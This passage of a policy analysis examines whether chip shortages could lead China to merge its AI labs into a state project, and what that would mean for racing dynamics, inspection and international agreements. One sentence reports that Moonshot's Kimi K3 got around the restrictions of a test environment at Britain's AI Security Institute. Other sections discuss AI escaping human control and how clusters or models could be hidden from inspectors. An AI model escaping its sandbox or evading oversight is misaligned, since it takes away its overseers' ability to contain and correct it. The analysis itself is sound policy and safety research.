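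In 2026, regulators were reportedly discussing limits on foreign access to the best Chinese models. Such limits would also give officials a say over where a lab can offer its most valuable product. Companies such as Moonshot look abroad for customers because prices in China are so low, so the limits would seriously threaten their business and give them a strong reason to stay on good terms with regulators.

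Both kinds of limit keep the people, models and profits that a future national project would need within Beijing's reach. But they apply to all labs equally. A founder who can't sell to Meta may also end up with a larger independent company, as Manus's did, which adds a competitor.

### How a shortage of money could concentrate the field

China may end up with fewer, larger labs even without a decision in Beijing, because most of its labs spend far more than they earn. Rhodium estimates that all Chinese AI models bring in about $10.7 billion a year, a tenth of the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. That covers less than 8% of the infrastructure spending Rhodium expects for 2026. Logan Wright, who co-wrote the report, thinks financing limits "will be probably more decisive" than the chip shortage in the long run, according to Stan. Liang has said of DeepSeek, "We simply can't afford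 to train the largest models."

Export controls make each chip more expensive, as the price of a B300 server shows, so a lab needs several times as much capital to buy the same compute. Wright may be right that money will be the tighter limit, but chip scarcity is part of the reason.

Rhodium expects AI infrastructure spending to grow by 39% in 2027. If the money available to labs grew at that rate every year while the cost of staying near the frontier doubled, and there was enough for ten labs in the first year, there would be enough for seven in the second, about five in the third, and three or four in the fourth. These rates are illustrative, and cheaper training methods would slow the decline. But the number of labs that the money can support falls whenever the cost of competing rises faster than the supply of capital.

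Investors have already become more cautious. China's STAR 50 index of technology shares fell 43% between late July and late November. Zhipu and MiniMax shares had dropped earlier, partly because early investors sold as soon as they were allowed to. *Where Capital Is Flowing in China's AI Market* (2026), by PitchBook, which tracks private investment, describes Chinese AI investors' chances to cash out as recovering but selective. ChinaTalk's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* describes the opposite problem, a rush of concentrated capital that the industry can't absorb. Both can be true when investors crowd into a few well-known companies and avoid the rest.

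The companies most likely to survive a long shortage have other businesses that can pay for AI. ByteDance's chatbot Doubao has more than 200 million daily users but brings in less than 1 million yuan a day, while its video app Douyin earns over 1 billion yuan a day from advertising. But even the largest companies are under financial pressure. In August, Alibaba announced a plan to sell HK$80 billion of new shares, and Caixin Global (2026) reports Moody's view that Chinese cloud companies find it harder to raise money than American ones because investors value their shares less.

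If smaller labs run out of money, the technology companies that already own part of them are the most natural rescuers. Tencent has put 20 billion yuan into DeepSeek over two rounds, about two thirds as much as all the state investors combined. Several such rescues could leave China with three or four large private groups, each with its own chips, cloud business and AI lab.

State money could change that outcome if private investors withdrew. Banks, carriers and insurers would then be among the few who could pay for the next training run, and they could attach conditions, including a merger. DeepSeek's second round shows how quickly the state's share can grow, even with plenty of private buyers. But Rhodium expects state investment to keep going mainly to chips rather than frontier labs. Under that policy, officials would let some labs fail and leave Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance to hire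 their researchers.

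## Whether scarcity is what drives central control

Chinese ministries proposed a nationwide system of data centers at the end of 2020, almost two years before the United States restricted sales of AI chips. The chip shortage therefore can't have started the program that people most often cite as a sign of centralization. The shortage could still have changed the program's purpose or pushed Beijing further than it would otherwise have gone.

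### Computing policy before the controls

The early dates in this timeline come mostly from Huld, in *Eastern Data, Western Computing*, a guide for foreign businesses.

| Date | Chinese computing policy | Other events |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2020 | The NDRC and three other agencies propose a national system of data centers | |
| May 2021 | A plan sets out regional computing hubs | |
| February 2022 | The NDRC approves the last of the eight hubs, and East Data West Computing begins | |
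| October 2022 | | First broad US controls on AI chips |
| November 2022 | | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| March 2023 | The Party creates the Central Science and Technology Commission | |
| October 2023 | The MIIT and other agencies set computing targets for 2025 | Washington tightens the controls |
| January 2025 | The NDRC publishes guidelines for data infrastructure | DeepSeek releases R1 |
| April 2025 | | Washington restricts the H20 |
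| January 2026 | | Washington agrees to consider H200 sales |
| March 2026 | The 15th Five-Year Plan calls for orderly construction of computing infrastructure | |
| April 2026 | Computing becomes one of six national infrastructure networks | |
| November 2026 | Three agencies plan a unified monitoring and scheduling platform | Washington restricts chips rented to Chinese companies |

When the program began, NDRC official Sun Wei attributed it to shortages of land and energy in the east and compared it to the canals that carry water from southern China to the north, according to the government website gov.cn. At the launch of the 2021 plan, another NDRC official had talked about the free flow of data and new sources of growth (China Daily (2021)).

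The original plan also divided work between regions in a way that makes little sense as a response to scarce AI chips. According to Huld's guide, written soon after the 2022 approvals, eastern data centers would keep AI and other work that needed quick responses, while western ones would mainly store data, make backups and run analysis that could wait. The guide also lists Nvidia, Intel and AMD among the foreign companies with a large presence in Chinese data centers.

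The United States had already put Huawei on a trade blacklist in 2019, so planners had some reason to worry about foreign technology. But sending backups to Guizhou would have done very little to address that worry.

### What changed after October 2022

A year after the controls, MIIT's *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure* (2023) called for AI computing centers in the western hubs also, and for platforms that could schedule work across different kinds of chips. Such platforms would help a country that had to combine Nvidia chips with several Chinese makes.

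*China's AI development model in an era of technological deglobalization*, a study by the German research institute MERICS, describes such efforts as partly a response to the controls. Its main example is China Computing Net, a network led by Peng Cheng Laboratory that combines different kinds of chips. But when its first three provinces joined, the network coordinated only a little over 3 EFLOPS, according to Feng's *China's national computing power network accepts first provinces*. That is equivalent to about 3,000 H100s if the figure is for 16-bit arithmetic.

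The MIIT's targets don't suggest an emergency effort to overcome an AI chip shortage. The ministry wanted more than 300 EFLOPS of computing by 2025, with only 35% (105 EFLOPS) for AI. Harithas appears to have compared this same 300 EFLOPS with American AI chips, and that comparison is even less useful because most of the target was for other kinds of computing. By June 2025 China had about 790 EFLOPS of AI compute, more than seven times the AI target. Even if the two figures use different numerical precisions, the MIIT greatly underestimated how much AI compute China would build.

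ChatGPT appeared less than two months after the controls, so it is hard to attribute the changes to them. ChatGPT would have made Chinese officials want more AI data centers even if Nvidia could have sold them everything it made. The controls explain the interest in mixing different chips better than they explain the interest in AI itself.

In DigiChina's forum, Schaefer makes a stronger case for the controls' influence. Schaefer argues that China's problem in making advanced chips is now mostly engineering, and that the state can do little more to speed up the research. Officials can do more to reduce wasted computing, which explains why the Five-Year Plan seeks to get more out of existing hardware. One source of waste is the small data centers that government agencies and state companies run for themselves, which compete for the same scarce AI chips.

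Schaefer also says that a leaner system would benefit China however the chip controls turn out. Beijing therefore had a reason to adopt the policy anyway, which makes it harder to know how much of it the controls caused. Officials were already worried about waste before October 2022. The hub approvals required an average "availability rate" of at least 65%. This may mean the share of server racks in use, since the same English phrase translates a Chinese term for that in the 2023 plan. Huld takes it to mean the share of time a data center is working, but nobody would accept one that was down a third of the time. If the approvals meant rack use, Beijing was setting utilization targets while Chinese companies could still buy Nvidia's best chips. The controls made wasted capacity more expensive and gave officials a reason to worry about chips as well as racks.

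The language of national planning changed more clearly. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics counts 52 mentions of AI in the new Five-Year Plan, compared with six in its 2021 predecessor. Triolo notes that officials wrote the earlier plan before the main export controls, and that the new one contains much more about breaking bottlenecks and controlling critical technologies. But the new plan also came after ChatGPT's release, and its strongest language concerns technologies such as chips.

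### Other reasons for central planning

Economic stimulus explains much of the spending. Xinhua's *China builds national computing network as key pillar of new infrastructure* (2026) lists computing as one of the six networks of 2026, alongside water, electricity, telecommunications, underground pipes and logistics. The NDRC expects 4 trillion yuan of investment in computing networks by 2030 and about 5 trillion in underground pipes. Xinhua reports that the whole initiative aims to raise domestic demand and stabilize growth. American sanctions don't explain the spending on pipes, and China's planners would probably have included data centers in a construction program this large even without chip controls.

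The 2 trillion yuan plan that Bloomberg reported includes a quota for Chinese suppliers, which makes it look more like a response to insecurity. But Guang Yang, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, sees even this plan as part of a broader national infrastructure strategy (RCR Wireless' *China's reported AIDC plan could put telcos at center of AI ecosystem*).

Regional development and cheap inland power are the oldest motives, and they still matter. Even without US chip export controls, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia would want investment and have cheaper electricity than Shanghai. The local building boom gave Beijing another reason to intervene by leaving local governments with debts and empty server halls.

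The Chinese state was planning science and technology centrally years before the country's AI companies ran short of chips. *Reorganization of China's Science and Technology System* (Naughton, Cheung and colleagues, 2023) reports that a 15-year science plan that began in 2006 set up 16 centrally directed "megaprojects", and that in 2014 Xi praised the Chinese system's ability to concentrate effort on major undertakings. By 2017 the state had also begun naming a "national team" of AI companies. It made each one responsible for a particular field but left them as separate companies.

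The best test so far came in 2026, when Washington offered China some relief from the shortage in the form of H200 chips. If scarcity were the main reason for central control, Beijing should have loosened its control in response. Instead, it used import controls to keep the chips out for months and then admitted only small numbers. Beijing was willing to make the shortage worse to protect Chinese chipmakers and reduce its dependence on the United States, so central control caused some of the scarcity in 2026.

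Beijing might have been more welcoming of H200s if it had trusted the supply to last. A company that builds its business on them is in trouble if Washington changes its mind, as it did with the H20. This fear of future scarcity may influence Chinese policy more than the number of chips available in any one year.

### Does feeling behind tighten or loosen control?

If the shortage makes Chinese leaders feel they are losing, they might take charge of the labs or give them more freedom. In *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), Singer and Sheehan argue that leaders in that position usually give more freedom. In their account, Beijing relies on technology companies for growth when it feels weak and reasserts control when it feels strong.

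They divide AI policy since 2017 into four periods. At first Beijing thought it was catching up and regulated very little. By 2020 Chinese companies dominated the world market for facial recognition, and in 2021 the economy grew by 8.4%. Officials felt able to discipline companies such as Alibaba and the ride-hailing service Didi, and they nearly destroyed the private tutoring industry.

ChatGPT ended that confidence while the economy was also in trouble. In April 2023 the internet regulator proposed requiring AI developers to guarantee the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of their training data and output, which no developer could have done. Companies and scholars objected, and in July the regulator issued much softer rules. It also delayed plans for a comprehensive AI law.

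The fourth period began in early 2025 with DeepSeek's success. Provincial officials reportedly started screening the company's potential investors and told headhunters to stop recruiting its staff. Some employees reportedly gave up their passports. DeepSeek was short of chips throughout, but officials tightened control over it only after it produced a model worth protecting.

By this logic, a shortage severe enough to push Chinese labs well behind would make Beijing *less* likely to interfere with them. But the record covers only about two full swings between loosening and tightening. Until 2025, economic strength and technological confidence rose and fell together, so the earlier periods can't show which mattered more. And the harsh draft of April 2023 came when China already felt behind, which suggests regulators' first instinct was still to control.

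Naughton and colleagues find the opposite pattern in Chinese science policy. They count three occasions before 2023 when the leadership responded to a foreign threat by creating a powerful central body for technology. These followed the split with the Soviet Union, the sanctions after the Tiananmen crackdown of 1989, and the American bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999. They treat the creation of the Central Science and Technology Commission, largely a response to American sanctions, as the fourth.

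Both patterns appeared in 2023, when the Party created its new commission in March and regulators softened their AI rules in July. The two accounts are compatible because they concern different kinds of control. Singer and Sheehan mostly describe what the state lets companies do, while Naughton and colleagues describe how it organizes work on things the country lacks. A government that feels behind can relax its rules for AI developers while tightening its control over chipmaking.

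That combination fits 2026 fairly well. China has strong models and weak chips. Beijing has restricted the labs' staff, foreign buyers and perhaps exports, but it has intervened much more directly in who makes and buys chips. Some mixture of the two accounts would fit almost any year, though, and neither directly addresses moving chips from one lab to another.

The renting rule of November 2026 could be a better test. If Chinese models fall behind over the next year, Singer and Sheehan's account suggests the government would restrict labs less and help them more. That help could be extra chips for several companies or a merger, so looser regulation wouldn't rule out a national project.

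### The science ministry's expansion and retreat

Beijing has already tried to give one ministry more power over research, and it later reversed much of the change. In 2018 the Ministry of Science and Technology took over the agency for recruiting foreign experts and the country's main foundation for basic research, which had funded 120,000 projects the year before. It also became responsible for a national platform to oversee research funding, as Prest explained for the British Council.

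In the CSIS paper, Harithas calls the expansion "a classic centralization overreach" because the ministry ended up overloaded with administrative work. According to the paper, the ministry absorbed work from 15 other state organizations, but that number probably refers to all the ministries in that year's government reorganization. In 2023 the ministry lost direct management of research projects and its authority over high-technology zones. Caixin's *Why China Is Restructuring Its Science and Tech Ministry* (2023) describes this as the ministry's third reorganization in six years.

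Chinese officials describe the principle as "separating athletes from referees", meaning that the ministry was supposed to plan and supervise research while others managed the projects. The 2018 reorganization had the same goal, and Naughton and colleagues take the goal's reappearance five years later as a sign that the first attempt had failed.

The 2023 reform gave the Party leadership more authority over the goals of science policy, even as it moved routine management to other agencies. The science ministry, now smaller, became the office of a new Party commission that sets national priorities, assigns major research tasks and can issue rules in its own name. If Beijing organized AI in the same way, a commission would choose the targets and companies would train the models.

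This reform, too, was only partly a response to American pressure. Planning for it began in 2018, well before the AI chip controls, though the US government was already trying to keep advanced chipmaking machines out of China.

Naughton and colleagues expected Xi to chair the commission and thought its influence would depend on his personal commitment. Ding Xuexiang became chair instead. Harithas attributes the choice to respect for Ding's engineering training, but it could also mean that Xi was less committed to the commission than its founding suggested.

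### When Beijing has concentrated resources

The best-known precedent is the nuclear and satellite program of the 1960s, which Chinese writers call "Two Bombs, One Satellite". China had been working on nuclear weapons since the late 1950s, and after the Soviet split it created a commission under Premier Zhou Enlai to run the effort. Zhou also led the government, so he could order 26 ministries and about 900 other organizations to work together. Between 1964 and 1970, China tested an atomic bomb and a hydrogen bomb and launched a satellite.

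Zhang Yunquan, a computer scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, has proposed the same approach for AI. At the national political meetings in 2024, he complained that the "battle of a hundred models" had spread computing power too thin and delayed a "sovereign-level" model. He wanted the state to coordinate resources and form teams modeled on the nuclear program. His argument matches Harithas's and shows that the idea has some support in China. More than two years later, however, there is no public sign that Beijing has adopted it.

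China's secret effort to build extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines resembles the nuclear program much more closely. These machines use very short-wavelength light to print the finest circuits on chips. Only the Dutch company ASML sells them, and it has never sold one to a customer in China. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) describes a prototype in Shenzhen that former ASML engineers built by reverse-engineering the company's machines. The government runs the project, and Huawei coordinates companies and research institutes with thousands of engineers. Some recruits received identity cards in false names. About 100 recent graduates, each with a camera over their desk, take apart and reassemble machine parts and earn bonuses when they succeed.

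The effort is part of a state drive that began around 2019, soon after the US government started pressing the Dutch government to block EUV sales. In this case, the loss of a foreign product probably did lead to central direction. But the project is meant to make chips less scarce, and it doesn't put existing chips under a single AI lab's control.

The prototype produces the right kind of light but had made no working chips by August 2026, according to *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026). The government's goal is to make working chips by 2028, but people close to the project told Reuters that 2030 was more realistic. *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026) uses the late 2030s as its starting estimate for commercial-scale machines. ASML took 18 years to go from its first prototype to commercial chips, and at that pace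 China would get there in about 2043. But China can copy a finished design, and ASML couldn't.

Announcements about this work warrant some caution. Korean engineers cited in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) suspect that Chinese teams publicize prototypes to attract funding and to persuade Washington that its controls are pointless.

Other precedents are less clear. The state's main chip fund, started in 2014, has bought shares in many companies across the industry, so it concentrated money without creating a single organization. Mobile networks are a useful comparison because China already had capable companies and a fairly clear technical goal. The state supported Huawei and ZTE, but they remained separate companies.

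| Effort | How clear was the goal? | Could companies already do it? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons and satellite | Very clear | No | One central program succeeded by 1970 |
| Weapons drive after 1999 | Partly clear, with many different weapons | Mostly state arms makers | Central direction, and faster military modernization |
| State chip funds | Broad, since they covered a whole industry | Some could do parts of it | Many companies got money, but SMIC remains well behind TSMC |
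| 5G networks | Fairly clear | Yes | The state backed companies, which became world leaders |
| EUV machines | Very clear, with a working machine to copy | No | A state-run effort has a prototype but no chips |
| Frontier AI | Unclear, because the frontier keeps moving | Yes | Several companies compete close to the frontier |

Frontier AI most resembles 5G. A planner could tell engineers to match the best American model, but that model might be out of date by the time they finished. The people who know how to train such a model already work for DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and their rivals, whereas no Chinese company could build an EUV machine.

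Some Chinese science-policy specialists make a similar distinction. Li Zhe, of a research institute for science and technology strategy, considers the whole-of-nation system best suited to key technologies that the state needs and generally unsuitable for innovation driven by market competition. Even the current version of the system usually works through many separate consortia. By 2023 there were perhaps fifty national consortia and hundreds in the provinces, each with a lead organization responsible for a particular target. The consortium that Naughton and colleagues describe in most detail, for a type of microwave chip, had 21 members, including 11 companies, of which only two were private.

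Five precedents are too few to show that Beijing centralizes because it has a clear goal and lacks capable companies. The two conditions tend to occur together, since the state takes over most completely in fields such as nuclear weapons, where there was never a commercial market. Successful programs are also easier to find in the historical record than failed ones. China often keeps the details of such efforts secret. The Shenzhen prototype had existed for most of a year before Reuters reported it, so a small national AI effort could exist without outsiders knowing. One that used most of the country's compute would be much harder to hide, because Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent would have to explain to customers and suppliers where their chips had gone.

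AI could also become more like EUV. If the chip shortage left every Chinese lab so far behind that none could plausibly catch up alone, Beijing would have less to lose by combining them. It would also have a specific target to copy, in the form of a recent American model.

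## What one concentrated Chinese project would mean for racing and agreement

If Beijing merged China's AI labs, fewer developers would be racing, but the merged lab would be closer to the American leaders than any Chinese lab is now. In the best-known model of an AI race, having fewer developers usually lowers the risk of disaster, while a smaller gap between them raises it.

### How racing leads teams to cut corners

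The model comes from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*. It makes four main assumptions:

- Each team has a capability, drawn at random between zero and some maximum, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1.
- Precautions slow a team down. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins the race.
- The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. Otherwise there is a disaster.
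- A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 minus its "enmity" toward the rival, so at an enmity of 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader is 0.3 ahead of the runner-up, and enmity is 0.6. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, the runner-up can win only by cutting its own safety to just under 0.2, which gives it an expected payoff of about 0.2. Letting the leader win gives the runner-up the same expected payoff, because it has a 50% chance of an outcome it values at 0.4. If the leader were any more careful, the runner-up would do better by lowering its own safety enough to win. The leader's safety is therefore the gap divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

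The paper's formulas give these probabilities of disaster when the maximum capability is 1:

| What each team knows | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

The percentages depend on arbitrary units and aren't forecasts, but the comparisons between them are more useful. Teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. More enmity between teams raises the risk, and so do more teams, with one exception. If capability matters much more than cutting corners and each team knows only its own capability, extra teams lower the risk, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team that cut corners.

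Armstrong and colleagues conclude that encouraging teams to merge is the most helpful way to reduce their number.

### Fewer racers, but a closer one

In this model, a merger reduces the number of teams without making the merged team stronger. Suppose there are five American and five Chinese labs, enmity is 1 and all capabilities are known. Merging the Chinese labs cuts the number of teams from ten to six and lowers the average risk from 91% to 86%.

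A real merger would also pool chips. In the earlier illustrative arithmetic, China's best developer would go from 20% of the American leader's compute to 34%, even if half of China's compute kept serving users. If that made the merged project the runner-up and cut the leader's advantage from 0.3 to 0.1, the risk in the model would rise from 70% to 90%. That increase would far outweigh the benefit of having four fewer teams.

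But the merged project might not become the runner-up. When capabilities are known, only the gap between the top two teams matters, and American companies currently hold both places. A Chinese project that moved from fifth place to third would not affect the leader's safety.

That result assumes that every team has the same enmity, which is doubtful here. A company that loses the race loses customers, while a government may fear for its security. Armstrong and colleagues mention unequal enmity as a possible refinement but don't work it out. Suppose the second American lab is 0.2 behind the leader with an enmity of 0.5, which allows the leader a safety level of 0.4. A Chinese project 0.3 behind with an enmity of 1 would allow only 0.3, so the leader would have to reduce safety because of the third-place team. This example suggests that state control could make the race more dangerous even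 if pooling added little capability.

The model also ignores mistakes by developers that lose the race. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) assumes instead that any developer can cause a disaster, whether or not it wins. This makes a merger look better. If five Chinese labs each had an independent 4% chance of causing a disaster, the chance that at least one did would be about 18%. A single project four times as dangerous as each lab would have a 16% chance, which is still slightly lower.

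Jensen and colleagues mostly agree with the older model about the effect of a close race, though. When more capable AI is much harder to make safe, cheaper compute for the weaker competitor narrows the gap and encourages both sides to skimp on safety. Pooling would have a similar effect, since it gives more compute to the side that is behind. A large enough subsidy makes the race safer, because the recipient can take precautions and still win comfortably, but China doesn't have nearly enough chips for pooling to do the same.

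In both models, teams choose their level of safety once. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two developers can speed up or pause at any time, and the risk depends on how far the more advanced one is ahead of safety research. Both race if the danger is low, but if it is high enough, they can hold back without a treaty. The leader then pauses at a certain distance ahead of safety research, while the follower keeps racing until it catches up with the leader. At that point both pause, unless they are already too far ahead of safety research.

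A closer Chinese project might therefore reach mutual restraint sooner, which is the opposite of what Armstrong and colleagues' model suggests. But it would have no reason to slow down before then. Fudenberg and Koh's model is about companies, though they think the results might also apply to the United States and China. Much depends on whether the leaders of a Chinese project would think a disaster likely enough to stop for.

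### One counterpart and fewer sites

The main argument for preferring a single project is that it would make agreements easier. American negotiators would know whose work an agreement had to cover, and Beijing could stop that work with one order. At present, an agreement to limit training would have to bind Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek, Moonshot and several other developers.

This advantage is smaller than it sounds. Beijing can already overrule its largest companies, as it did when it cancelled Ant Group's share sale, so it could probably order them all to stop a certain kind of training. And a Chinese merger would still leave several American companies racing one another.

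Inspection is a better reason to want concentration. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a method that wouldn't require any new technology:

1. Each government declares its data centers and registers the AI chips in them.
2. Foreign inspectors visit and check that a random sample of the chips is there.
3. Cameras and controls at the exits make sure that chips don't leave.
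4. Inspectors track new chips from the factory. Fewer than 20 facilities in the world make the most advanced ones.

Inspectors also have to check what the chips are doing, which is harder. They could rerun a sample of the declared jobs in a data center that both sides trust. Another option is to limit the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips could keep its fast internal links but have only enough outside bandwidth to send and receive text, so it could answer users' questions but not join a large training run.

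All of this is easier when the chips are in a few places. Scher and Thiergart stress that the chips' location matters, not who owns or uses them. Ten companies with their chips on three campuses would be much easier to inspect than one national project spread over forty cities. China could therefore make inspection easier without merging any labs. Huge sites such as Horinger already bring some of the chips together.

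A national project would also leave many chips outside its main sites, and inspectors couldn't ignore them. Scher and Thiergart warn that a government trying to evade an agreement might combine many data centers with about 5,000 chips each. The nine-cluster Chinese run showed that this can work, though far below the frontier. The Chinese government itself doesn't yet monitor all of the country's AI compute, and no accurate export record shows where smuggled chips went. Inspectors would therefore depend heavily on Beijing's own declaration.

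Graylin and colleagues report that several participants at the Shanghai AI conference in July volunteered support for an international standard for safety evaluation, modeled on the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Participants also doubted that the United States would keep its side of an agreement. Their support for safety evaluation doesn't imply support for counting chips in a state laboratory, which is much more intrusive than testing a finished model.

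### What a state project could hide

A single project might be easier to negotiate with but harder for outsiders to detect. In the CSIS paper, Harithas argues that China will hide its strengths as well as its weaknesses. It could put large clusters in aluminum smelters or in industrial parks near dams such as the Three Gorges, where their electricity use would look normal. It might also set modest public targets to avoid provoking Washington, and Harithas suggests that the 300 EFLOPS target for the national computing network was one.

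This is an inference from what a Chinese planner would have reason to do. Harithas doesn't identify a hidden cluster or cite anyone who has seen one. A simpler explanation for the modest target is that officials underestimated how quickly AI would grow. Worrying about hidden clusters is still reasonable. Scher and Thiergart think secret data centers would be hard to find, and recommend tracking chips rather than searching for buildings. They consider a building search more promising if only sites with over 50,000 chips matter, a threshold that a frontier cluster would meet.

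A model would be easier to hide than a cluster. Outsiders know a lot about Chinese AI because private labs release their models to win users. In August 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around the restrictions of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). A state laboratory with no customers to attract could keep its best models for government use and publish nothing, so foreign researchers might never be able to test a similar model.

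A project that also did military work would be especially hard to inspect, because inspectors who checked its chips might learn about its weapons. In November Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That agreement concerns how armed forces use AI, so it wouldn't give inspectors access to a military laboratory or limit what the laboratory trains.

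In Armstrong and colleagues' model, secrecy can make a race safer, because a leader that doesn't know a rival is close has less reason to cut corners. But they add that secrecy can hinder trust and agreements. Fudenberg and Koh find the same problem when rivals see each other's progress only after a delay. A longer delay lets a developer get further ahead before the other responds, which makes breaking a pause more tempting. If Harithas is right that outsiders would learn of Chinese breakthroughs one or two years late, a mutual pause would be very hard to sustain. Jensen and colleagues cite a study that finds openness about capabilities usually reduces risk, except in very intense races that a developer can almost certainly win by cutting corners. Secrecy is therefore an advantage only if cooperation is unlikely anyway.

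State control could also change how much risk the people in charge accept. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), officials might tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. Private executives in a race face a similar temptation, but a government can usually restrain their companies, while few people in China could restrain a project that the top leadership had ordered. Chinese officials' own rule for science policy, "separating athletes from referees", would be hard to follow if the state both ran the only project and oversaw it.

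### Does scarcity leave less for safety?

Several Chinese participants at the Shanghai conference argued that the American controls make AI more dangerous. In their view, a lab short of chips has less compute for safety testing and is more likely to cut corners. If Washington really cared about safety, they said, it would let China have more compute.

The Chinese participants had an interest in making this argument, because they most often asked the United States to remove companies from its sanctions and export-control lists, and they also wanted access to TSMC's factories. The argument could still be right, since safety work uses chips that could otherwise train models or serve customers.

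The amount of safety work that extra chips would support depends on how labs divide them. In the reference case in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), a lab puts 50% of its compute into making models more capable, 5% into safety research and 45% into serving customers. If a Chinese lab divided 100,000 extra chips this way, 50,000 would go to making models more capable and 5,000 to safety research. The actual safety share may be lower in China, because Graylin and colleagues report that its leading labs generally treat safety as a matter of regulatory compliance rather than a research priority.

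Testing is also one of the easier jobs for a country with scattered chips, though thoroughly testing a large model that works for hours on each task would take many chips.

Jensen and colleagues' model shows when the participants' argument holds. When compute gets more expensive for two identical competitors, both do less safety work but also build weaker AI, which may be easier to make safe. Which effect is larger depends on how quickly safety gets harder as AI improves. Suppose a lab's safety and performance each grow with the square root of the compute spent on them, and the lab halves both compute budgets. If a 1% gain in performance makes the AI 0.5% less safe, the odds of avoiding a disaster fall by about 16%. If it makes the AI 1.5% less safe, the odds improve by about 19%. Nobody knows which case is closer to reality. The export controls also affect only one side of the race, so a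 result for identical competitors doesn't apply to them directly.

A national project could set aside more compute for safety without getting more chips. In Gan's scenario, shifting compute from customers to safety research early cuts the chance of catastrophe from an assumed 75% to 51%. Customers lose 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received during the period of rapid progress. But Beijing could also use its control over users' compute to put all of it into a faster race. Foreign inspectors would struggle to tell the difference because, as Gan notes, safety research is hard to distinguish from capability research and can make models more capable.

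### What Beijing says about losing control

Chinese officials have become much more explicit about the danger that AI might escape human control. The cyberspace regulator first described such a scenario in 2024. The latest version of its safety framework warns that AI may begin to accelerate its own progress (Thorbecke, 2026, *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*). In July, Xi said that AI should "always remain under human control".

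On November 16 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, went further in *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026), an essay on the difficulties of governing AI globally. The essay says that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals that conflict with human expectations and might even threaten human survival. *Qiushi*'s website repeated the passage on November 27. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Matt Sheehan considers it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. jacquesthibs adds that some readers may take it as the journal's own view and not a change in policy.

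In July, Graylin thought American proposals about loss of control were unlikely to get far in Beijing because regulators there cared mostly about political content. At the same conference, Triolo saw views on safety starting to change. The *Qiushi* essay fits Triolo's view better.

Diplomacy has moved more slowly than the rhetoric. In September the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). When the leaders met again in Shenzhen on November 19, Xi called for more coordination against AI's security risks (Xiong, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). The next day Trump said they had agreed on "joint guardrails", though neither government has explained what these would be. Trump has also rejected global regulation of AI (Euronews, *Trump rejects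 global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

None of these Chinese statements proposes to slow AI development or let foreigners inspect data centers. The *Qiushi* essay recommends starting with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. It calls for firm safety limits but says each country should choose how to regulate. It also blames export controls for the lack of progress on military AI and joint risk assessment.

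Concern about losing control of AI could even encourage a national project, since a government that thinks AI is dangerous may want it in state hands. Fear of American AI could have the same effect. In September the state security minister, Chen Yixin, warned that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could threaten China's critical infrastructure.

### What each outcome would mean for the argument over chip controls

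If scarcity did push Beijing into a single project, critics could say that the controls had replaced several open commercial labs with one secretive state rival. But looser controls would also narrow China's gap with the American leader. If they doubled China's supply, the leading Chinese lab in the earlier illustration would have 40% of the American leader's compute, compared with 34% for a partial pool under the present controls, and the other Chinese labs would still be racing. The case for loosening is therefore weak if the main danger is a close race, but stronger if it is hostility and secrecy.

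Supporters of export controls could say that the Chinese project was smaller than it would have been without them. But if the controls were meant to give American labs enough of a lead to slow down safely, China would reduce that lead by pooling its compute. Berg and Ho's estimate suggests that the United States could restore the lead by pooling its own compute, but both countries would then have state projects.

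If Beijing built a national project for reasons other than compute scarcity, such as fear of AI itself, export controls would still limit its size, and critics couldn't blame the controls for creating it.

If Chinese AI stays divided among labs, export controls keep each lab further from the frontier, but an agreement has to cover more developers. Outsiders can keep testing the open models those developers release, though anyone else can use them.

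Export controls have their most mixed effects on the prospects for an agreement. Scher and Thiergart name the controls as one way to keep AI chips in fewer countries, which means an inspection system needs fewer governments. The controls also give Washington something to trade for inspections, since Chinese companies badly want relief. But new restrictions make talks harder. According to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026), analysts think the latest chip curbs will test the fragile détente between the two countries. A trade would be difficult in any case, because Washington can reimpose a restriction within weeks, and Beijing couldn't then take back what inspectors had learned about its data centers.
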